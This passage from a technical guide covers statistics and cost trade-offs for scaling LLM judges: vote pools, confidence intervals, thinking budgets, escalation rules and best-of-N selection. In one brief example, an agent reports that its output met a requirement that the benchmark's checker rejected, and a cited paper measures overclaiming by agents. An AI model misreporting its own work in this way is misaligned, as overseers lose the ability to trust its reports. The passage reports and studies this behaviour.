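Detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 82% would take about 6,030 items per setting if each setting were tested on different items. If the settings share only 200 items and the result changes on 10% of them, the test would reliably detect only gains of about six points or more. Many experiments on judges use fewer than 200 items.

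More calls per item can partly replace labels. Miller's full formula replaces d − δ² with

ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B,

where ω² is how much the true gain varies between items, σ_A² and σ_B² are the random variation of single verdicts at the two settings, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of calls. In the middle row of the table, suppose that ω² is 0.02 and random variation accounts for the remaining 0.08. Eight calls per setting would shrink the random part to 0.01 and the number of items to about 590. The test would then use about 9,400 calls instead of 3,900, which is a good trade if experts have to write the labels.

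The test items also need to be hard enough to leave the judge room to improve. A method that removes a quarter of a judge's errors raises its score by five points if it starts at 80%, but by only one point if it starts at 96%. In *TimeStampEval* (2025), a test of search accuracy, allowing the model to think raised accuracy from 37% to as much as 77% with the worst prompt, and from 89% to 96% with the best. Wrong labels reduce the room for improvement further, because even a perfect judge would score below 100%.

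Finally, an evaluator should choose k and the token cap on one set of items and report accuracy on another. If eight settings are equally accurate and their measurements have independent errors with a standard deviation of one point, the highest-scoring setting will look about 1.4 points better than it is, on average. Testing all eight on the same items reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) notes that in systems built around LLM judges, the data used to tune the judge is rarely kept separate from the data used to validate it.

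### Collect a pool of verdicts and average over subsets

For each item, collect K verdicts at one thinking length. To estimate the accuracy of a three-vote majority, don't take the first three verdicts, which may be a lucky draw. Average over every possible set of three. If c of the K verdicts are right, the share of sets of size k with a right majority is

the sum, for j from (k + 1)/2 to k, of C(c, j) × C(K − c, k − j) / C(K, k).

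If six of nine verdicts are right, 65 of the 84 possible sets of three contain at least two right verdicts. The table gives the result for three items.

| Right verdicts out of 9 | 1 vote | 3 votes | 5 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 6 | 0.667 | 0.774 | 0.881 |
| 2 | 0.222 | 0.083 | 0.000 |
| Average | 0.630 | 0.619 | 0.627 |

The average over all items is one point on the vote-accuracy curve. This estimate is unbiased for any k up to K. At k = K there is only one set of verdicts to choose, so each item scores 0 or 1 and the estimate is noisier. It is therefore best to make K larger than the largest k of interest.

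Drawing the same verdict more than once biases the estimate, because the copies make the judge look more repeatable than it is. For an item with six right verdicts out of nine, it gives a three-vote accuracy of 0.741 instead of 0.774. Where an exact formula is awkward, as with averaged scores, a few hundred random subsets drawn without repeats are enough. A pilot with two calls per item can rule out a large gain from repeated verdicts before anyone pays for the whole pool.

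Each verdict must come from a new model call, because reusing stored answers makes the curve look flatter than it is. Identical long passages of reasoning at temperature 1 suggest that answers are being reused.

The verdicts must also be scored against reference labels, not the judge's own majority. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 records of agents' work eight times each. All eight verdicts agreed on 91.1% of the records, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. This repeatability is good evidence that random variation between calls did not drive the paper's findings, but it doesn't show how accurate the verdicts were.

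### Calculate intervals over items

Repeated verdicts on the same item are not independent, so treating nine verdicts on each of 200 items as 1,800 independent samples understates the standard error. For a judge that is right 76% of the time, this gives a standard error of 1.0 point, but the correct figure is 3.0 points if the judge always gives the same verdict on an item. Averaging the verdicts on each item first, then dividing the standard deviation of these averages by the square root of the number of items, gives the correct standard error.

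Different judges on a panel can also make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ignoring this correlation changed the outcome of a significance test in up to 28% of comparisons.

Items can also depend on each other, as when a benchmark checks 20 rubric lines on one report. To account for this, Miller adds up the deviations from the mean within each group of related items, squares each total, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of items. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, this gave a standard error of 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the usual formula.

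To compare two settings, subtract their results item by item and calculate the interval from the differences. Arawjo simulated many methods on tests with 15 to 100 items. For paired right-or-wrong results, the best was an interval by Bonett and Price. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the items, were too narrow even with 100 items. If the new setting corrects b of n verdicts and spoils c, the Bonett–Price estimate of the gain is

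g = (b − c) / (n + 2),

and its 95% margin is

1.96 × √{[(b + c + 2)/(n + 2) − g²] / (n + 2)}.

In Li and Wagle's test of 231 questions, letting the judge think for up to 1,024 tokens corrected 24 answers and made 6 correct ones wrong, which puts the gain in accuracy between 3.1 and 12.4 percentage points. With a cap of 512 tokens, thinking corrected 17 answers and made 9 wrong, which puts the gain between −1.0 and 7.9 points, a range that includes zero.

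A useful final check is to compare a setting with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, which compares two samples from the same model, so any difference is noise. For a judge, the equivalent is to split the pool of verdicts in half and analyse the halves as if they came from two settings. If repeated splits often produce a "significant" difference, the intervals are too narrow.

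### Check how much the judge actually thought

Raising a model's effort level may not make it think longer. In July 2026, Won and colleagues sent their dilemmas to Claude Opus 5 at five effort levels, with 720 calls at each.

| Effort | Calls with visible thinking | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0.0% |
| Medium | 0 | 0.0% |
| High | 24 | 3.3% |
| Extra high | 81 | 11.2% |
| Maximum | 157 | 21.8% |

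The model's choices were about equally consistent at every level, but this is weak evidence about the effect of thinking because thinking rarely occurred. Even if thinking raised a judge's accuracy by 20 points whenever it occurred, it would raise the average by only 0.7 points if it occurred 3.3% of the time.

The task was to answer short dilemmas with a single letter, so a judge checking a long solution may think more often. The rate also depends on the setup. The same model thought on 68.3% of calls at maximum effort when the prompts were in Korean and thinking was switched on explicitly.

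Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, measured the effect of effort settings by dividing the average number of thinking tokens at high effort by the number at low effort. For GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, this ratio was about 1.0 on arithmetic problems, and the differences were modest even on tasks that needed more reasoning. They concluded that the setting limits how much a model can think but doesn't control how much it does. Their evidence comes from one family of models solving short problems. In *OSWorld-Pro*, two judges wrote about nine times as much at maximum effort as with no reasoning, so the effect of the setting needs to be checked for each judge and task.

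Token budgets can be just as misleading, because a model may use far more or fewer tokens than its budget. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, on grade-school mathematics, Qwen3-8B used 433 thinking tokens when asked for 256 and 735 when asked for 1,024. Accuracy was flat across the budgets, but thinking increased only 1.7-fold while the budget increased fourfold. In *TimeStampEval*, the model typically used 600 to 850 tokens whether its budget was 1,000 or 20,000.

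A results table should give three figures for each setting: the average number of thinking tokens, the share of calls with any thinking, and the share that reached the cap. The last one matters because a cap can end a call before the verdict. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025), on a model that reasons about images, gives an accuracy of 68.9% with no thinking, 61.6% with a cap of 1,024 tokens, and 75.2% at about 8,000 tokens. The model was solving problems rather than judging, but a judge cut off by a cap would face the same difficulty.

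Two precautions keep missing verdicts from being mistaken for an effect of short thinking. The first is to close the reasoning at the cap and prompt for an answer. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) does this by adding an end-of-thinking marker and the words "Final Answer:". The second is to reserve tokens for the verdict. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) found that its judge never needed more than 100 tokens for a verdict on RewardBench, and reserved that many at every thinking length.

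### Track the verdicts that flip

A judge can have the same accuracy at two thinking lengths even though some of its verdicts differ, as with Gemini 3.1 Pro in Grayzel's study. Zhou and colleagues call a change from wrong to right a positive flip and a change from right to wrong a negative flip. They calculate the ratio of negative to positive flips as the thinking budget grows. When the ratio is above 1, the extra thinking lowers accuracy.

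The number of positive flips minus the number of negative flips, divided by the number of items, must equal the change in accuracy. Zhou and colleagues' counts fail this check too. They imply a net loss of 55 answers out of 60 between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, but accuracy fell by only 0.9 points.

They used temperature 0, where most flips come from the change in length. A judge at a higher temperature also flips at random. If q, its chance of a right verdict, is 0.7 on an item at both lengths, the item has a 21% chance of a positive flip and a 21% chance of a negative one, even though the judge's accuracy hasn't changed. To allow for this, researchers can count the flips between two runs at the same length as a baseline, or compare each item's share of right verdicts in the two pools. If an item goes from nine right verdicts out of nine to two out of nine, the judge's reasoning is worth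 reading in full to see whether the judge reasoned its way from a right verdict to a wrong one or reached the cap.

### Choose the unit for the horizontal axis

Compute can be counted in several units, and each one hides something.

| Unit | Best for | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking tokens | Comparing lengths for one judge | The cost of reading the item, and differences between models |
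| Calls | Vote-accuracy curves | Differences in length between calls |
| Money | Comparing models or methods | Price changes and discounts for repeated input |
| Time | Tasks where someone is waiting | Server load and the number of parallel calls |

The shape of a scaling curve can depend on whether it plots accuracy against tokens or money. In *OSWorld-Pro*, GPT-5.6 Sol's gain required a large increase in tokens but only a small increase in cost, because most of the money was spent on reading the screenshots.

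*Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025) counts thinking tokens and calls separately, because a budget of 6,000 tokens can go into one call or into three calls of 2,000 each. A plot against total tokens puts these two very different methods at the same place on the axis. Recording the input tokens, thinking tokens, other output tokens, price and waiting time of every call, including failed calls and retries, makes it possible to plot accuracy against any of them later. The axis should show the average amount used, not the amount requested.

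### When to extend a fitted curve

A pool of K verdicts per item gives the voting curve directly up to K votes. Extending it past K requires an assumption about how many items have q close to one half, so a fitted distribution of q can forecast the effect of a few more votes but not the limit of the curve.

For thinking length, *Think More or Read More?* (2026) models a solver's accuracy at a cap of g tokens as

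β(g) = p_max × φ(g),

where p_max is the accuracy with unlimited room and φ rises from 0 to 1. One way to read φ(g) is as the probability that a solution fits within g tokens. The result is an S-shaped curve that starts near zero, rises sharply around the length a typical solution needs, and then flattens.

A judge that must give a verdict doesn't start at zero. If a₀ is its accuracy without thinking, a more suitable version is

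A(g) = a₀ + (p_max − a₀) × φ(g).

When p_max is above a₀, both versions can only rise or flatten, so neither can predict a decline like the one Zhou and colleagues found on science questions after 10,000 tokens.

Different curves can also fit the same data but predict different accuracies outside its range. In Li and Wagle's test, accuracy rose from 84.8% to 94.8% as the cap went from 512 to 4,096 tokens, an average of 3.3 points per doubling. A straight line through those two points predicts 98.1% at 8,192 tokens and an impossible 101.5% at 16,384. Because a test of 231 questions is noisy, a curve that levels off at 96% would also fit.

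One way to test a fitted curve is to fit it without the longest setting, then predict the accuracy at that setting. If the prediction falls outside the measured interval, the curve should not be extended beyond the data. If it falls inside, extending the curve by one more doubling is a reasonable guess, but anything further needs a new measurement.

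## Deciding how much judging to buy

A measured scaling curve shows a judge's accuracy at each level of compute. To choose a level, a developer also needs to know the cost of a call and the cost of a wrong verdict.

### The marginal value of one more verdict

The marginal value of extra compute is the accuracy it adds, multiplied by the cost of a wrong verdict. The compute is worth buying when that value exceeds its price. If A(k) is the accuracy of a majority of k votes, L is the cost of a wrong verdict and c is the price of a call, two more votes pay for themselves when

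L × [A(k + 2) − A(k)] > 2c.

This example uses the mixed judge, which has q = 0.85 on 80% of items and q = 0.10 on the other 20%. It assumes that a call costs 1 cent and a wrong verdict costs $1, perhaps because someone has to find the mistake and undo it. In the table, the total cost per item is the price of the calls plus the expected cost of errors. The last two columns apply if voting stops as soon as one verdict has a majority.

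| Votes | Accuracy (%) | Value of the last two votes | Total cost, all votes | Average calls, early stop | Total cost, early stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | – | 31.0¢ | 1.00 | 31.0¢ |
| 3 | 75.7 | 5.7¢ | 27.3¢ | 2.24 | 26.5¢ |
| 5 | 78.0 | 2.3¢ | 27.0¢ | 3.45 | 25.4¢ |
| 7 | 79.1 | 1.0¢ | 27.9¢ | 4.63 | 25.5¢ |
| 9 | 79.6 | 0.5¢ | 29.4¢ | 5.81 | 26.2¢ |

Each pair of votes costs 2 cents, so five votes are the best choice. That choice depends on L, the cost of a wrong verdict. A single call is cheapest if L is below 35 cents, and nine votes are cheapest if L is $5.

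The same test works for thinking length. In Li and Wagle's experiment, raising the thinking cap from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens increased average use by 707 tokens and accuracy by 3.0 points. At $10 per million output tokens, the extra thinking costs 0.7 cents, so it is worth buying if a wrong verdict costs more than about 24 cents.

Testing one step at a time can lead a buyer to stop too early. In the same experiment, a cap of 256 thinking tokens was slightly less accurate than no thinking, so someone who tested only that small step would have bought no thinking at all. Going straight to the 4,096-token cap adds 13.4 points of accuracy for 1.8 cents, which is worthwhile if a wrong verdict costs more than about 14 cents. In some cases, accuracy also dips before it rises as votes are added, so it is safer to compare the total cost at every measured setting.

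### Stopping when the vote is settled

In a vote of five, three matching verdicts settle the result, so stopping there gives the same verdict as casting all five votes. For the mixed judge, this cuts the average number of calls from 5 to 3.45.

A different rule stops when one verdict leads the other by a fixed number of votes. For a lead of m, the final verdict is right with probability

q^m / (q^m + (1 − q)^m).

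Stopping at a lead of three, the mixed judge is right on 79.6% of items, the same as with a nine-vote majority, but it needs 4.1 calls on average. The total cost falls to 24.5 cents, lower than any entry in the table. The rule saves calls by stopping early on items where the verdicts agree and making more calls where they are split. An item with q at one half would take nine calls on average, and sometimes many more, so the rule needs a limit on calls per item.

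Stopping early means making calls one after another, which can take up to five times as long as running five in parallel. A compromise is to run three at once and add more only if their verdicts disagree.

A judge that looks for the earliest wrong step in a solution can check the steps in order and stop at the first one it rejects. With one call per step, stopping at step 3 of 8 saves five calls.

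None of these rules detects a consistent mistake. On the mixed judge's hard items, where q is 0.10, the lead-of-three rule stops after 3.7 calls on average and gives the wrong verdict 99.9% of the time.

### Escalating when cheap verdicts disagree

A developer can also run a cheap judge twice and pay for a better judgment only if the two verdicts differ. The better judgment might come from a larger model, a longer chain of reasoning or a person. Suppose the mixed judge is the cheap one and costs 1 cent a call, while the better judge costs 10 cents and is right on 95% of each kind of item.

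Two calls to the mixed judge are both right on 58% of items, both wrong on 18%, and differ on 24%. Only the items where they differ go to the costly judge.

| Policy | Accuracy (%) | Judging cost per item | Total cost at $1 per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap judge once | 70.0 | 1.0¢ | 31.0¢ |
| Cheap judge twice, escalate if the verdicts differ | 80.8 | 4.4¢ | 23.6¢ |
| Costly judge on every item | 95.0 | 10.0¢ | 15.0¢ |
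| Cheap judge once, escalate if a perfect check finds an error | 98.5 | 4.0¢ | 5.5¢ |

Escalating on disagreement is more accurate than using the cheap judge alone, but its accuracy can't exceed 82%, however good the expensive judge is. On the other 18% of items, the cheap judge gives the same wrong verdict twice, so those items are never escalated. Of the first three policies, escalating on disagreement is the cheapest only if a wrong verdict costs between about 31 and 39 cents.

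To find out how much this matters, the developer can send a random sample of the agreed items to an expert. Here, the expert would find about 24% of them wrong. At that rate, costly judgments would raise accuracy on the agreed items by about 19 points, net of the new errors they introduce. At $1 per error, that gain is worth 19 cents per item, and each judgment costs 10 cents, so the developer should escalate the agreed items too.

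The 95% is optimistic, though. If the expensive judge shares the cheap one's errors, it will confirm many of them. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, more expensive models from the same developers repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident mistakes. The RACER router in *Reasoning Is Not Free* doesn't depend on disagreement, because it routes each case before any judge gives a verdict.

### An escalation rule from agents

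The last row of the table, with its perfect check, resembles a rule that *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested on agents and on models answering single questions, but not on judges. The rule starts at the model's lowest reasoning effort and retries at the highest only if the first attempt fails an external check, such as a benchmark's hidden tests. When it retries, the cost includes both attempts.

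The rule was tested with eight models on four benchmarks, two of them made up of agent tasks. In every case, it matched or beat the success rate of always using the highest effort. The median saving was 25.3% on competition mathematics, 41.5% on graduate-level science questions and 15.5% on a set of software-engineering tasks. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 83.0% to 88.6% while its cost fell by 17.4%, but four of the eight models cost more with the rule than without it.

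The higher success rates are not surprising, since the rule keeps every first-attempt success and retries every failure once, while a fixed high-effort run gets only one attempt. The savings are more informative. They arise because high effort cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest effort, even on tasks that every effort level solved.

Without the check, the benefit mostly disappeared. When the models chose their own effort level from the task description, they did not consistently do better than a random choice. An agent's own checking could not replace the external check either. On one Terminal-Bench task, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort reported that its output met a numerical requirement, but the benchmark's checker rejected the output. The low-effort attempt passed.

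Developers usually use a judge because they have no such check. They can still apply the rule to the parts of an answer that a program can test, such as whether code runs, and leave the rest to the judge. If they use disagreement between verdicts as the trigger instead, their results will probably be closer to the second row of the table than to the fourth.

### More answers or better judging

In best-of-N selection, the budget covers both writing answers and judging them. The final answer is right only if at least one candidate is right and the judge picks a right one.

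Suppose each candidate answer has a 40% chance of being right. A judge accepts or rejects each one, and the software picks at random from those accepted. If the judge rejects them all, the software picks at random from the full set. The table compares a weak judge, which accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, with a strong judge, which accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones.

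| Judge | 1 candidate | 2 | 4 | 8 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40.0% | 49.6% | 55.7% | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| Strong | 40.0% | 59.2% | 76.8% | 84.7% | 85.7% |

With the weak judge, eight candidates are hardly better than four, because about 43% of the answers it accepts are wrong regardless of the number of candidates. The strong judge does better with two candidates than the weak judge does with any number. Even a strong judge needs more than one candidate to choose from, so the first few answers are always worth generating.

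### Eight judged answers against 64 scored ones

Kim and colleagues tested this trade-off with three generators on seven benchmarks of mathematics, code and science. Each generator wrote 64 answers per question. Direct scorers, which output a number without reasoning, chose among up to 64 answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, judged at most eight answers, which kept the total compute similar. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the chosen answer was correct, averaged over generators and benchmarks.

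| Evaluator | 1 answer | 2 | 4 | 8 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scorer of whole answers, 27B | 38.2 | 41.8 | 43.4 | 44.8 | 45.4 |
| Strongest direct scorer of steps, 72B | 38.2 | 42.9 | 45.4 | 48.2 | 50.6 |
| A weak direct scorer of steps, 8B | 38.2 | 40.2 | 40.0 | 39.4 | 35.5 |
| Reasoning judge, whole answer | 38.2 | 43.9 | 47.7 | 51.1 | – |
| Reasoning judge, each step | 38.2 | 43.6 | 46.9 | 50.3 | – |
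| Reasoning judge, average of both | 38.2 | 44.4 | 48.5 | 52.0 | – |

The reasoning judge with eight answers beat the 27B scorer with 64 by 6.6 points, but it beat the 72B scorer by only 1.4, much less than the 4.3 to 6.6 reported in the paper's introduction. The researchers also repeated the eight-answer test and put the score between 47.6 and 55.6, which includes the 72B scorer's 50.6. The evidence for choosing better judging over more answers is therefore strong against ordinary scorers but weak against the best one.

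Most of the reasoning judge's gain came from a single call on each answer. Adding a call for every step, about ten per answer, raised the score by only 0.9 points. Judging only the individual steps did slightly worse than judging the whole answer in one call, unlike on ProcessBench, where the task was to find the first error. Here the judge only needed to rank answers, and a judge that checks every step may reject a right answer because of a flaw that doesn't affect the result.

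The reasoning judge led the 72B scorer by 1.5 points with two answers and by 3.8 points with eight. Good judging matters more when there are more answers to separate. The reasoning judge also led outside mathematics and code. On economics, engineering and law questions, it reached 58.3% with eight answers, while the best direct scorer reached 55.1% with 64.

Long reasoning seems to be an important part of this result, since judges that write only a short explanation did worse. Prometheus 2, a family of models trained to judge, scored no higher than 41.9 in the same test. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, introduced a benchmark for this kind of use, called JETTS. They tested ten judges of 7 to 70 billion parameters on answers from eight generators, in three roles:

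- **Reranking.** The judge picks the best of several finished answers. Judges were competitive with direct scorers of whole answers.
- **Beam search.** The generator writes several versions of the next step, and the judge decides which to continue from. Judges were consistently worse than direct scorers of steps.
- **Refinement.** The judge writes a critique, and the generator revises its answer. The critiques did not help the generators write better answers.

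A developer with judges like these would do better to spend the budget on choosing among finished answers than on critiques.

### When more answers make the choice worse

The weak 8B scorer in Kim and colleagues' table did best when choosing from two answers. When choosing from 64, it did worse than a random pick. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) presents a simplified mathematical model in which this can happen.

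In this model, each answer is a number y, and the generator's answers follow a bell curve. The judge gives an answer the score r = −(y − R)², where R is the number the judge treats as correct, so answers closer to R score higher. The software draws k answers and favours those with high scores. A temperature setting controls how strongly it favours them, and at zero it always picks the highest-scoring answer.

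Suppose the right number is 10 and the generator's answers average 8 with a standard deviation of 2. The judge scores answers as if the right number were 20, so it nearly always picks the largest answer. The table gives the average squared error of the chosen answer.

| Answers drawn | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 8.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 3.5 | about 8 |

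At first the judge helps, because the generator's answers are too low on average and the judge picks higher ones. With more draws, the largest answer overshoots 10, and by 64 draws the benefit of selection is gone. If the judge's target were 10.5, the error would keep falling towards 0.25.

Halder and Pehlevan prove that, in general, each extra answer reduces the error when the judge's target is close enough to the truth. When the target is far off, drawing more than a certain number of answers can increase the error. Lowering the temperature makes the software follow the judge's scores more strictly, which shrinks the range of judges for which more answers always help. A judge with exactly the right target and a temperature of zero has the lowest error, which falls in proportion to 1/k², where k is the number of answers.

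The predictions were tested on grade-school mathematics problems, using two small generators and either Mistral-7B-Instruct or a direct scorer of steps as the judge. There was again a best number of answers, N, and a best temperature. Developers can't use the formulas to calculate the best N for a real judge, because real answers are not points on a line. It is therefore better to measure accuracy at several values of N than to assume that the largest is best.

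### Choosing among an agent's attempts

Kwok and colleagues applied their expected-score method to best-of-N selection on Terminal-Bench 2. GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each task, and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared them in pairs. A single attempt succeeded on 83.1% of tasks and the chosen attempt on 86.5%. A perfect selector would have reached 92.1%, so using the judge gained 3.4 of the 9 available percentage points. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so the gain is about three tasks and its size is uncertain.

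Five attempts form ten pairs, and the method judged each pair eight times on each of three criteria, for a total of 240 judgments per task. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the method chose among three attempts, one from each of three models. It reached 78.2%, compared with 76.8% for the best of the three models and 84.4% for a perfect selector.

Comparing every pair of attempts becomes expensive as their number grows. For example, 20 attempts form 190 pairs. Kwok and colleagues therefore first arrange the attempts in a random ring and compare each with its two neighbours. They then take the k attempts that do best as "pivots" and compare every other attempt only with those. The table shows the results with 20 attempts per task from another agent setup.

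| Method | Pairs compared, all tasks | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no judging | 0 | 52.6 |
| 1 pivot | 2,570 | 65.8 |
| 3 pivots | 4,723 | 66.2 |
| 9 pivots | 9,630 | 67.1 |
| Every pair | 13,111 | 67.4 |

The first 2,570 comparisons raised the success rate by 13.2 points, while the other 10,541 added only 1.6 points, which is between one and two tasks. Unless a failed task is very expensive, one pivot is enough here.

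### Planning the split from a pilot

Where a developer uses judge calls can matter as much as how many they use. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure*, a 2026 paper, reports an experiment on 500 mathematics problems in which checking every intermediate state took 64 verifier calls and gave 45.0% accuracy. Filtering the states first took 58 calls and gave 47.6%, and adding a further scoring component to the filter took 54 calls and gave 51.8%.

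The best division of resources between generating answers and judging them can also change partway through a question. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) studies systems that have a noisy scorer that uses few resources and a verifier that uses many, and that repeatedly decide whether to generate another answer or verify an existing one. Verifying is the better choice when the answer the scorer rated highest is probably right, but generating another may be better when all the answers so far look poor.

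A simpler approach is to fix the split in advance, using a small set of labelled questions. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (October 2026) presents a method for this called SPLIT. SPLIT uses the labelled set to estimate how much questions vary in difficulty, which mistakes different models share, and how strongly repeated calls to the verifier are correlated. An exact formula then gives the chance of submitting a right answer for each combination of models, number of answers and amount of verification.

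The tests used public data from seven benchmarks covering mathematics, science, code and software-engineering agents. SPLIT's choice came within 0.02 to 0.8 points of the best split in hindsight, while every fixed rule tested lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. When the verifier limited success, SPLIT was better than a fitted power law at forecasting far beyond the size of the pilot, though the paper also reports cases where it did worse.
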